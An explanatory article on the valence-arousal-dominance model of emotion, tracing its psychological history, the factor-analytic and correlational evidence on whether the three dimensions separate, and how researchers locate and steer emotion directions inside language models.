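# Valence, arousal and dominance as a representation of emotion in language models, and where the three dimensions fail to separate

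## What valence, arousal and dominance mean, and how a model can carry them

Valence, arousal and dominance (VAD) are three numbers psychologists use to describe an emotion. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, arousal is how activated or calm it is, and dominance is how in control or powerless the person feels. Earlier authors call valence "pleasure" and the scheme PAD.

Psychologists devised the scheme in the twentieth century to measure people's feelings and the emotional connotations of words. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They score the emotion in a model's text on the three scales, look for the same quantities in the numbers the model computes internally, and alter those numbers to see whether its behaviour changes. How much they can learn this way depends on whether the three dimensions are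 separate.

### The dimensions in everyday terms

Coffee raises arousal, a free choice of breakfast raises dominance, and a crowded, dirty bus lowers valence. These examples come from *Incorporating Emotions and Personality in Artificial Intelligence Software*, an undated web page by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, who developed the PAD model with James Russell. A person can also feel powerless without feeling bad. In another example from the page, the interior of a cathedral makes a visitor feel small, which lowers dominance, but if the visitor also feels pleasure and high arousal, the emotion is probably awe.

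*Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance* (Mehrabian, 1996) gives sample emotions for each end of each scale. Excitement and tranquillity are both pleasant but differ widely in arousal. Humiliation and boredom are both unpleasant. Arousal covers mental alertness as well as physical activity, so concentration counts as high and sleep as low. Writers often define arousal as intensity, which is slightly inaccurate because grief can be very intense and still leave a person slow and inactive.

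Words can be rated on the same scales as feelings. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) contains ratings for about 55,000 English words and phrases. In it, "banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", "nervous" has higher arousal than "lazy", and "fight" has higher dominance than "delicate". Mohammad warned raters not to confuse dominance with liking, since something can be positive but weak, like a flower petal, or negative but strong, like a tyrant.

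Dominance is the least clearly defined of the three dimensions, because researchers ask different questions about it. Mohammad asked how strongly a word suggests power or competence. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) asked people how much in control they felt while reading the word. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (Choudhury, Kumar and Martin, 2025) defined dominance for its participants as control over one's own feelings. These questions can produce opposite answers. For example, a tyrant has power, which makes a person facing one feel powerless. Mehrabian accordingly treats a person's felt dominance as the inverse of the potency of what they are reacting to.

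### Anger, fear, contentment and sadness

The table places four emotions on the scales. The figures for anger and fear come from Mehrabian's web page, and those for contentment and sadness come from *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (Bergeron, Dhossou and colleagues, 2026), a project to predict how museum visitors will respond to paintings. The two sources use different scales, so comparing anger with fear, or contentment with sadness, is safer than comparing figures across the pairs.

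| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fear | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Contentment | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Sadness | −0.90 | −0.42 | −0.67 |

Contentment and sadness differ on all three dimensions, though contentment is slightly activated here and one might have expected it to be calm. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated. They differ by 0.13 on valence and 0.01 on arousal, but by 0.68 on dominance. The main difference is that an angry person feels more in control. Mehrabian obtained such figures by asking between 20 and 50 people to rate each emotion term and averaging their answers.

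Choudhury and colleagues wrote a practice question on this contrast for their participants, who had to choose whether sadness, anger or fear has valence −2.5, arousal 2.5 and dominance 2.0 on scales from −5 to 5. The answer is anger, because the high arousal counts against sadness and the positive dominance makes fear unlikely. Mehrabian gives the same reason for keeping a third dimension, since two would be simpler but would not adequately distinguish fear, sadness and anger.

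In the table, though, valence and dominance mostly have the same sign, which hints that they may be hard to separate. Both are positive for contentment and negative for fear and sadness. Only anger combines negative valence with positive dominance, and even then, fear is lower than anger on both dimensions.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In real models the list has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to explain the methods, because two numbers can be plotted as a point on a graph.

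Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers. A researcher gives the model many short stories about joy, calm, anger and sadness, and averages the hidden states for each emotion. The average across all four emotions is (4, 4). Subtracting this baseline from each emotion's average removes what the stories have in common, such as the story format, and leaves an emotion vector for each emotion.

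| Stories about | Average hidden state | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (7, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Calm | (7, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Anger | (1, 5) | (−3, 1) |
| Sadness | (1, 3) | (−3, −1) |

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the hidden states within each story from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then averaged across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. As a precaution, they also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

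A direction is a line through the space of hidden states along which some property seems to vary. In the toy model, the first number separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, so the valence direction is (1, 0). The second number separates joy and anger from calm and sadness, so the arousal direction is (0, 1).

A projection is a number that measures how far a hidden state lies along a direction. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives the projection. If a new sentence has the hidden state (6, 3), subtracting the baseline gives (2, −1). Its projection on valence is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, and its projection on arousal is −1. By this measure the sentence is pleasant and rather calm. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) applied the same arithmetic to word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for words, and found that anger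 scored higher than fear on dominance after valence was removed.

The valence direction was easy to see in the toy model, but it is hard to see among thousands of numbers, so researchers often use principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the toy model, the first component is (1, 0), with 90 percent of the variation, and the second is (0, 1), with the other 10 percent. The calculation doesn't label the components, so someone still has to compare them with human ratings before calling one of them valence. It also makes the components perpendicular whatever the data look like, so perpendicular components are not evidence that the emotions themselves separate neatly.

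Fear and anger match on valence and arousal, so a model with only those two dimensions would place them at almost the same point. Distinguishing them requires a third dimension, dominance.

### Changing a hidden state

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. If the toy model's hidden state for a sad sentence is (1, 3), adding four units of the valence direction changes it to (5, 3). The later layers then compute with the altered numbers, and the output may change.

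Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether steering changes the model's stated preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read half of the activities raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. These results are good evidence that the vectors affect what the model does, but weaker evidence about valence in particular, because bliss and hostility differ in more than pleasantness.

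Some researchers steer through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a hidden state into a list of features, only a few of them active, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Each feature has its own direction. In the toy model, an autoencoder with six features might turn the joy vector (3, 1) into the list (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1), where only the third and sixth features are active. If the third feature's direction is (1, 0) and the sixth's is (1, 1), then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) gives back (3, 1). Raising the third feature from 2 to 4 adds (2, 0), a push along valence, and gives (5, 1). Researchers hope that single features have clearer meanings than single numbers in a hidden state, so that they can change only the features tied to arousal, for example.

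### Representing an emotion and feeling one

These experiments study representations and behaviour, and do not show that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and they state that such patterns do not imply subjective experience. They also point out that similar methods could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and few people would conclude from a hunger vector that a language model is hungry.

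In one of their tests, a user writes cheerfully about feeling great after taking some Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the projection on the "terrified" vector increased in the later layers, although the user is not terrified. The vector seems to represent that terror is relevant to the situation, which is useful for predicting a suitable reply and doesn't require anyone to be afraid. The researchers also looked for an emotional state in the chatbot character that persists whatever the topic. They found no convincing sign of one, but they allow that the model could track such a state in some less direct way.

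### Correlation and right angles

Calling the three dimensions separate can mean either of two things. One is about how their scores correlate in a given set of measurements. Valence and dominance are correlated if words that score high on one tend to score high on the other, or if they tend to score low on it. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The other claim is about the angles between directions. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products gives zero. Moving the hidden state along one then leaves its projection on the other unchanged. If the directions are not orthogonal, both projections change. Suppose a model's dominance direction were (0.6, 0.8) and its valence direction were (1, 0). Adding five units of dominance would add (3, 4) to the hidden state, which would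 also raise the valence projection by 3.

Directions at right angles don't guarantee uncorrelated projections, or the reverse. The toy model's valence and arousal directions are exactly at right angles, and the projections of its four emotions onto them are uncorrelated. But in a collection of ten texts where four match the joy vector, four match sadness, one matches anger and one matches calm, valence and arousal correlate at 0.6 along the same two directions, because most of the pleasant texts are also lively. Projections can also be uncorrelated when the directions are not at right angles. Texts at (4, −3), (−4, 3), (0, 5) and (0, −5) from the baseline have uncorrelated projections on (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are only 53 degrees apart. The two properties are easier to confuse because psychologists often write "orthogonal" when they mean uncorrelated, as Mehrabian does of the PAD scales.

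Warriner and colleagues found in human ratings that words which make people feel happier also make them feel more in control, strongly enough to cast doubt on the idea of three independent dimensions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe the dimensions as "mutually independent" in the introduction to *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They steered a model along valence, arousal and dominance and reported separate effects of each on its reasoning and safety. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that the three are "not strictly orthogonal" and that their individual effects are therefore hard to disentangle. If steering meant to change dominance also raises valence, an improvement that seems to come from confidence may be due to pleasantness.

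## How the three dimensions were derived from human ratings

In *Outlines of Psychology* (1897), the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt sorted simple feelings along three "chief directions": pleasurable to unpleasurable, arousing to subduing, and strain to relaxation. In his account, a painful sensation brings a purely unpleasurable feeling, red is arousing and blue is subduing, and someone waiting for a sound feels strain, then relaxation when it comes.

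Wundt's list includes valence and arousal, but its third dimension, strain, is different from dominance. Strain relates to the timing of events, and a person can wait tensely whether or not they are in control. Wundt thought other dimensions were unlikely because, in his view, a feeling can only modify the present state, influence the next one, and depend on the one before. The psychologist William Moulton Marston later wrote that the theory rested "almost altogether upon introspection".

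### Rating words between opposites

The precursor of dominance came from research on word meaning. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) wanted to measure a word's connotations as well as what it refers to. They used the semantic differential, a form on which people rate a concept on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as rough and smooth.

The researchers tried not to choose adjectives based on their own theories, so they read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective they thought of after each. Nearly half of the 50 most common answers were evaluative, and "good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any others. From these answers, plus a few sensory pairs of their own, the researchers made 50 scales. They then paid 100 psychology students to rate 20 concepts on every scale, including "lady", "boulder", "sin",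 "tornado" and "cop". Each student made 1,000 judgments, plus some repeats to check reliability.

Many of the 50 scales overlap. For example, a person who calls something pleasant will usually call it nice too. Factor analysis estimates how few underlying quantities, called factors, could account for these overlaps.

### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose a group of people rate four characters on four scales, each running from −3 to 3 between two adjectives, and we average their answers. A positive average means the group rated the character closer to the first adjective.

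| | Good–bad | Brave–cowardly | Strong–weak | Rugged–delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grandmother | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Tyrant | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Coward | −2 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

The first step is to correlate every scale with every other. Good–bad correlates at 0.89 with brave–cowardly, 0.45 with strong–weak and −0.45 with rugged–delicate. Brave–cowardly correlates at 0.80 with strong–weak and 0 with rugged–delicate. Strong–weak correlates at 0.60 with rugged–delicate.

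The second step is to extract factors. One common method uses the principal components, described earlier, as the factors. Here the first accounts for 61 percent of the variance and the second for 39 percent, so two factors reproduce all four scales. Real ratings never fit this exactly. In this kind of analysis, a scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

The third step is rotation. We can plot the four scales as points, using their loadings as coordinates, and then turn the axes without moving the points. Turning the axes by 32 degrees makes the first one pass through the point for the good–bad scale.

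| Scale | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–bad | 0.85 | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Brave–cowardly | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Strong–weak | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Rugged–delicate | 0.09 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

We would probably have called the factors bravery and ruggedness before rotation, but evaluation and potency look like better names afterwards. Both versions fit the ratings equally well. Multiplying the matching loadings of two scales and adding the products gives their correlation. For brave–cowardly and strong–weak, the rotated loadings give 0.89 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.80, and the unrotated loadings also give 0.80. The ratings therefore don't determine where the axes go, and researchers usually look for "simple structure", in which each scale loads heavily on one factor and weakly on the others.

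We kept the axes at right angles when we rotated them, which forces the two factors to be uncorrelated. The hero and the grandmother score high on evaluation, and the hero and the tyrant score high on potency, so a character's score on one factor doesn't help predict its score on the other. But strong–weak, the scale most people would choose for potency, still correlates with good–bad at 0.45.

An oblique rotation doesn't require the axes to be at right angles. We could run one axis through good–bad and the other through strong–weak, and report two factors that correlate at 0.45. The same sixteen numbers fit both this description and one with uncorrelated factors. When a paper reports that factor analysis found independent dimensions, the independence may only result from choosing a rotation that forces the factors to be uncorrelated.

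### Evaluation, potency and activity

Osgood and colleagues kept their axes at right angles and described the resulting factors as uncorrelated. The first factor, evaluation, accounted for about 34 percent of the total variation in the ratings. Potency accounted for 8 percent and activity for 6. They stopped after a fourth factor, which accounted for less than 2 percent and which they could not interpret.

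Good–bad loaded at 0.88 on evaluation, strong–weak at 0.62 on potency and fast–slow at 0.70 on activity. Many other scales loaded on more than one factor, so scales in this founding study were correlated even though its factors were not. Brave–cowardly, for example, loaded at 0.44 on potency but 0.66 on evaluation, and by the multiplication above it must have correlated with good–bad at roughly 0.6. The researchers noticed that good, strong and active tended to go together, and suggested that this might be a cultural bias. They still thought there were independent factors, although it was "difficult to find many specific scales" free of evaluation.

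They checked the result with a second study that left out the concepts. Forty other students saw pairs of scales and chose, for example, whether "sharp" goes better with "relaxed" or with "tense". The researchers rotated the axes by hand to match the first study as closely as they could, but they pointed out that no rotation would produce a match if the scales were randomly related. Across the 50 scales, the results of the two studies correlated at 0.97 for evaluation, 0.68 for activity and only 0.45 for potency.

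A third study drew 289 adjective pairs from Roget's Thesaurus to avoid having too many evaluative words. The computer could handle only 76, so 18 advertising students sorted the pairs by meaning and the researchers dropped most of the near-duplicates. Another 100 students then rated 20 concepts on the remaining pairs. Evaluation, potency and activity were again the three largest factors before rotation. After the computer rotated the axes by a fixed rule, activity moved up to second and the factor closest to potency was listed fifth, though its loadings were still the second largest.

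The thesaurus study also found different kinds of goodness. Kind, grateful and beautiful leaned towards the weak end of potency, which the researchers called "meek goodness". Successful, important and progressive leaned towards activity, which they called "dynamic goodness". Whether good things seem strong therefore depends partly on which ones a study includes.

### From words to feelings

Mehrabian and Russell turned these factors into a description of feelings while studying people's surroundings. Their book *An Approach to Environmental Psychology* (1974) dealt with why a place makes people want to stay or leave, or to work or not. Russell said in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016) that they "drew mainly on prior research" for the three dimensions rather than discovering them in that project. In a 1974 paper, Mehrabian and Russell started from evaluation,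 activity and potency, and named the corresponding emotional responses pleasure, arousal and dominance.

Valence and arousal correspond directly to Osgood's evaluation and activity, but dominance is inversely related to potency, since people feel less in control when something seems strong. Warriner and colleagues found that people tend to feel more in control in response to pleasant words. One might expect the opposite, because Osgood and colleagues found that good things tend to seem strong. Felt control is therefore probably not just potency with the sign reversed, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

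Mehrabian and Russell tested whether the three dimensions were independent by writing six items for each and having people describe their feelings in various everyday settings. By Mehrabian's later account, the three scales accounted for 27, 23 and 14 percent of the variation in emotional responses, and the correlations between them were 0.07, 0.03 and 0.18, ignoring signs. These are correlations between people's actual scores, so factor rotation did not force them to be small. They support the original claim of near-independence, at least for those items and settings.

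Descriptions of the three dimensions later became stronger. In 1996, Mehrabian called them "nearly orthogonal", meaning nearly uncorrelated. In another paper, he and a co-author omitted "nearly" and described the three as "both necessary and sufficient" for characterising any emotional state.

*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) used the same scales and found a much higher correlation between valence and arousal. When 343 students reported their current feelings, the two correlated at 0.36, or 0.45 after a correction for measurement error. Across 28 emotion words, ratings of the two correlated at only 0.03. Russell's explanation was that the dimensions can be distinct in meaning and still vary together in life, as in the earlier collection of ten texts, if more people are delighted than tranquil and more are bored than angry.

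*Evidence for a Three-Factor Theory of Emotions* (Russell and Mehrabian, 1977) tested how well pleasure, arousal and dominance could predict scores on 42 scales of emotional response from other people's questionnaires. Mehrabian summarised the result as explaining almost all the reliable variation, meaning the part not due to measurement error. Russell wrote three years later that dominance had added a small but significant amount to the other two. The two summaries are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily miss how little dominance added.

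### Building scales that don't correlate

Mehrabian later replaced the 1974 scales with longer ones. For each item he chose two emotion terms that differed on one dimension and were nearly equal on the other two. A dominance item would pair a controlled feeling with a controlling one, both about equal in pleasure and arousal. Participants used the items to describe how they would feel in 80 systematically chosen situations, and he refined the scales over three studies. Mehrabian reports that the final set had 16 items for pleasure and nine each for arousal and dominance, and that no two dimensions' total scores correlated above 0.07.

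The invented table shows how the choice of items can remove a correlation between scales. Strong–weak correlates with good–bad at 0.45 and rugged–delicate at −0.45. Adding the two gives the hero 4, the grandmother −4, the tyrant 4 and the coward −4, and these totals don't correlate with good–bad. The new scale is a legitimate measure of potency, but it no longer shows that being strong and being good went together in these ratings.

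Mehrabian's scales are good evidence that people can report valence, arousal and dominance separately when the questions are designed for it, but much weaker evidence that the three vary separately in ordinary speech or writing, where nobody has balanced the words beforehand.

The Self-Assessment Manikin was designed to be quicker. People mark how they feel on three rows of cartoon figures, one row for each dimension. The figure in the pleasure row goes from smiling to frowning, and the one in the dominance row changes in size. In *Measuring emotion*, Bradley and Lang (1994) compared the Manikin with the 18 ratings of the 1974 scales, using pictures that varied in valence and intensity. The Manikin needs only three judgments per picture and no emotion words. But because each dimension has only one judgment, no second item can offset any influence of pleasantness on the dominance rating.

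### Why Russell dropped dominance

In 1980, Russell argued that two dimensions were enough. In his circumplex model, emotions lie around a circle, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Excitement is at the upper right because it is pleasant and high in arousal, and depression is opposite, at the lower left. Distress is at the upper left and contentment at the lower right.

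He first tested this by having 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories, such as pleasure, excitement and distress, and then arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the group's average also matched it. He then used the sorting to calculate an angle for each word, counting anticlockwise from pleasure. "Happy" was at 8 degrees, "excited" at 49, "tense" at 93, "miserable" at 189 and "calm" at 316.

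Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, grouped the same words by similarity. Russell used multidimensional scaling to place the words on a map, with similar words close together. Stress, which measures how poorly the map fits the similarity data, fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two. Adding a third dimension lowered it only to 0.053, and Russell could not readily interpret that dimension. The two-dimensional map looked very much like the circle from the first experiment.

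The students' reports of their own feelings were messier. The first two principal components of their answers on the 28 words accounted for 46 percent of the variation, and the next three added 13 percent. Russell rotated all five by Varimax, which keeps the axes at right angles, and labelled the resulting components happy–sad, tense–relaxed, sleepy, angry and alarmed. Earlier researchers had taken results like this as proof that there are six to twelve independent moods. Russell then scored each student on each component by averaging the words that belonged to it. Although the components were uncorrelated, the five scores were correlated, as in the invented table, and two dimensions accounted for 70 percent of their variation.

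Russell argued against including dominance because dimensions beyond valence and arousal explained little and researchers disagreed about what they were. He also argued that dominance describes what people believe about the causes or consequences of an emotion, not the emotion itself. On this view, the sense of control that separates anger from fear would be a belief about the situation.

The first part depends heavily on the choice of words. Russell used only 28, and his plots place "afraid" and "angry" close together, so the circle loses the contrast that dominance was meant to capture. Shaver and colleagues used 135 emotion terms in 1987 and compared maps with two and three dimensions. According to Mehrabian, they found that the third dimension, potency, was statistically justified and helped to separate the basic emotions. Russell had also asked his 343 students about dominance, but he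 used only their valence and arousal scores to place the words.

*Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) made the conceptual part the basis of a broader theory. It defined core affect as the state of feeling good or bad, energised or drained. A person can experience core affect as a mood, without attributing it to a cause, or can attribute it to a cause, which begins an emotional episode. Core affect does not include dominance, which enters, if at all, when the person interprets the situation. On this account, fear and anger can share the same core affect and still be different emotions.

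### The argument for four dimensions

In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine and colleagues (2007) studied the meaning of emotion words in three languages, using 144 features that might apply to each emotion. The features covered feelings, how a person appraises events, bodily changes, facial and vocal expression, what the person is inclined to do, and how they try to regulate the emotion.

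They concluded that a satisfactory description needs four dimensions, which were, in order of importance, pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. Control, which is close to dominance, ranked above arousal, one of the two dimensions that Russell kept.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an emotion. If researchers ask people how similar two feelings are, valence and arousal may account for most of the answers. Control and unpredictability are much more likely to appear if the researchers ask whether someone feeling an emotion expected the event, can influence it and wants to attack or run away. Russell could accept the finding of Fontaine and colleagues and reply that two of their four dimensions describe the circumstances of a feeling. That reply is weaker for written text, because a sentence about an angry person usually describes the circumstances too, and a reader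 or a language model has only the sentence to go on.

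## How strongly the three ratings are correlated in human data

Mehrabian kept valence, arousal and dominance nearly uncorrelated by balancing the items on his questionnaires. Affective norms, which are published average ratings of many words, are a harder test of whether the three are independent, because researchers mostly choose the words by how common they are. In these norms, pleasant words also tend to score high on dominance. Valence and arousal are related too, but the relationship is curved, so an ordinary correlation mostly fails to capture it.

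### The main sets of word ratings

Until about 2013, nearly all research relied on the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999. Participants rated 1,034 words on all three dimensions, using the cartoon figures of the Self-Assessment Manikin. Warriner and colleagues extended the list to 13,915 words and replaced the figures with numbers from 1 to 9. They recruited people online, and each session covered about 350 words on only one dimension, so the valence and dominance ratings came mostly from different people. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) collected ratings of 5,553 words for *The Glasgow Norms*. Each participant rated their words on nine scales, which included valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness and familiarity.

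*Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon, which used best–worst choices instead of rating scales. Raters saw four words at a time and picked, for example, the one with the most dominance and the one with the least. If a rater picks A as the most and D as the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. A word's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as the most, minus the share in which they chose it as the least. Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The second version, in 2025, kept these scores and added about 35,000 terms, which raters scored on a seven-point scale.

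Researchers usually check such ratings by measuring split-half reliability. They randomly split each word's ratings into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 means the halves agree perfectly.

| Norms | Items | Method | Valence–dominance | Valence–arousal | Arousal–dominance | Reliability (valence, arousal, dominance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
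| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 | Nine-point scale | 0.717 | −0.185 | −0.180 | 0.914, 0.689, 0.770 |
| Scott and colleagues | 5,553 | Nine-point scale | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.34 | No split-half figures |
| Mohammad, 2018 | 20,007 | Best–worst choices | 0.488 | −0.268 | 0.302 | 0.950, 0.899, 0.902 |
| Mohammad, 2025 | 55,001 | Seven-point scale for new terms | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 |

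The Glasgow figures are rank correlations, which use the order of the words but not the size of the gaps between them, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Scott and colleagues checked reliability using 55 words that appeared in both of their word lists, rather than split-half figures, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97 for valence and 0.88 for dominance. Bradley and Lang reported no correlations between the dimensions of ANEW, but other researchers have since calculated some from their published ratings.

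### Valence and dominance rise together

In the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, valence and dominance have a correlation of 0.717. Squaring it gives the shared variance, so a straight line can predict 51 percent of the variance in dominance from valence. The typical error of these predictions is still 70 percent as large as it would be if we guessed the average dominance rating every time, because the square root of the remaining 49 percent is 0.70.

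Warriner and colleagues found that a straight line described the relationship between valence and dominance well, and better than a curve did, which was not true of the other two pairs. The words they found lowest in dominance are mostly unpleasant, such as "dementia" (1.68), "earthquake" (2.14) and "rapist" (2.21). The highest are mostly pleasant and include "smile", "successful" and "incredible", all above 7.7.

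In Mohammad's 2018 ratings, valence and dominance have a correlation of 0.488, which means they share 24 percent of their variance. Mohammad calls them "only slightly correlated", which understates the relationship. The correlation is just below 0.5, the level above which Scott and colleagues, following a common convention, treat correlations as large.

Scott and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on all nine of their scales, and valence and dominance both loaded at about 0.92 on a single factor, which they named Emotion. This is limited evidence that dominance measures nothing beyond valence, because the analysis was not designed to test that. Only one scale measured dominance, and two scales that correlate at 0.68 will tend to load on the same factor when nine scales are reduced to four factors.

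Random error in the ratings makes correlations look smaller than they are, because the error in one rating is unrelated to the error in the other. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives 0.717 / √(0.914 × 0.770) = 0.85 for Warriner and colleagues, and 0.53 for Mohammad's 2018 ratings. Both are probably slight overestimates, because the reliabilities are for averages over half the raters, and averages over all of them are more reliable. But the correction makes it harder to attribute the correlation to careless raters, unless their errors favoured pleasant words.

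### Valence and arousal form a V

Very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing, and neutral words tend to be calm. On a graph with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis, the words form a V or a U. The falling and rising halves can cancel out, so the linear correlation between valence and arousal can be near zero even though the two are related.

| Word | Valence | Arousal |
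|---|---|---|
| Murder | −2 | 2 |
| Drizzle | −1 | 1 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |
| Picnic | 1 | 1 |
| Triumph | 2 | 2 |

Because the average valence is 0, the correlation has the same sign as the sum of each word's valence times its arousal. That sum is −4 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 0, so the correlation is exactly 0. Yet valence determines arousal exactly, since each word's arousal is its valence without the minus sign. The correlation is −1 across the words from "murder" to "table" and 1 across those from "table" to "triumph".

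The choice of words also affects the correlation. Removing "triumph" leaves four words with a correlation of −0.63, while removing "murder" instead leaves four with a correlation of 0.63. The same rule connects valence and arousal in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation could reach opposite conclusions from two samples of the same vocabulary.

Human ratings only loosely follow a V shape, in which arousal rises as words become more pleasant or more unpleasant. In the ratings collected by Warriner and colleagues, valence and arousal correlated at 0.273 among words with valence above 6 and at −0.293 among words with valence below 4. Across all the words, a straight-line fit on valence explains about 3 percent of the variation in arousal, and a curved fit explains 14 percent.

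The V-shaped relation between valence and arousal is clearer in ANEW. In *The adaptation of the Affective Norms for English Words*, Soares, Comesaña and colleagues (2011) had 958 students rate Portuguese translations of the ANEW words and compared their ratings with the American and Spanish ones.

| Ratings of ANEW words | Valence–arousal, pleasant words | Valence–arousal, unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
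| American | 0.64 | −0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| Portuguese | 0.27 | −0.58 |

A curve based on valence explains about 29 percent of the variation in arousal in the American and Spanish ratings and 39 percent in the Portuguese. The relationship is stronger among pleasant words for the Americans and among unpleasant words for the other two groups, although all three groups rated versions of the same words. In the Portuguese ratings, 435 of the 579 pleasant words fell in the calm half of the arousal scale, and 319 of the 455 unpleasant words fell in the excited half. An experimenter who compares typical pleasant words with typical unpleasant ones is therefore also comparing calm words with arousing ones.

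The Glasgow norms are harder to explain. Their valence–arousal correlation is positive, at 0.35, whereas Warriner and colleagues and Mohammad both found a negative one. The choice of words could account for the difference, since an uneven V can produce either sign, as with the invented words. But it may not be the main reason, because the arousal ratings in the Glasgow norms and those of Warriner and colleagues correlate at only 0.62 on the 4,073 words they share. The raters may have meant different things by arousal. Scott and colleagues say that rank correlations allow for nonlinear relationships, but this is true only if the curve keeps rising or keeps falling. A V does neither, and the rank correlation of the five invented words is also 0.

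In another analysis, part of a study of how quickly people recognise words, Scott and colleagues replaced valence with its distance from the midpoint of the scale, so that "murder" and "triumph" would both score high. Arousal and this distance then loaded together on one component, at 0.81 and 0.88, which shows the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal more clearly. Dominance had a component almost to itself, so it looks like part of valence when valence runs from bad to good, but looks separate when only the distance from neutral is measured.

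Warriner (2014), in *The interplay of language and emotion*, traced part of the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal to the vocabulary itself. English has more words than expected that are either emotional and arousing or neutral and calm. Warriner suggests that people need words for dangers and thrills and also for mundane things. If so, a list of common words will show a V regardless of how feelings work.

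Arousal and dominance also form a shallow U in the ratings of Warriner and colleagues. Arousal correlates positively with dominance among words with dominance ratings above 6 (0.139) and negatively among those with ratings below 4 (−0.193). Since dominance follows valence so closely in these ratings, the U may mostly reflect the curve between valence and arousal.

### Valence and arousal in people's own feelings

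A correlation between ratings across words does not necessarily hold across moments in a person's life. In Russell's 1980 results, the correlation was much higher in students' current feelings than across emotion words.

Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, examined eight data sets in which people reported their feelings in the laboratory or in daily life. On average, they found a weak V-shaped relation, with arousal rising as feelings became more positive or more negative. Individuals differed widely, however. Arousal rose in some people as they felt better and in others as they felt worse, so the average relation was a poor guide to any one person.

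In *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe*, Yik and colleagues (2023) asked people in 33 societies how they had felt at a remembered moment. In the combined answers, arousal rose as feelings became more pleasant but did not rise as they became more unpleasant, which fits neither independence nor a symmetrical V. Valence explained between 5 and 43 percent of the variation in arousal, depending on the sample. The V therefore seems fairly dependable in word lists but much less so in people's reports of their own feelings.

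### Why pleasant words go with control

Part of the correlation between valence and dominance probably comes from the things the words refer to. Warriner and colleagues found that every disease name they looked at was rated more unpleasant, more arousing and lower in control than the median word. A serious illness is unpleasant and hard to control, so a rater who understood both questions perfectly would still rate it low on valence and dominance. Soares and colleagues also found lower dominance for unpleasant words. They thought it plausible that bad things make people feel less in control, but urged caution because so few researchers had studied dominance.

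The correlation between valence and dominance differs between lexicons even when the words are the same, so vocabulary cannot be the only cause. Mohammad's 2018 lexicon includes all 13,915 words that Warriner and colleagues used. On those words, valence and dominance correlate at 0.463 in Mohammad's ratings and 0.717 in Warriner's. This difference must come from the raters or from what the researchers asked them to do.

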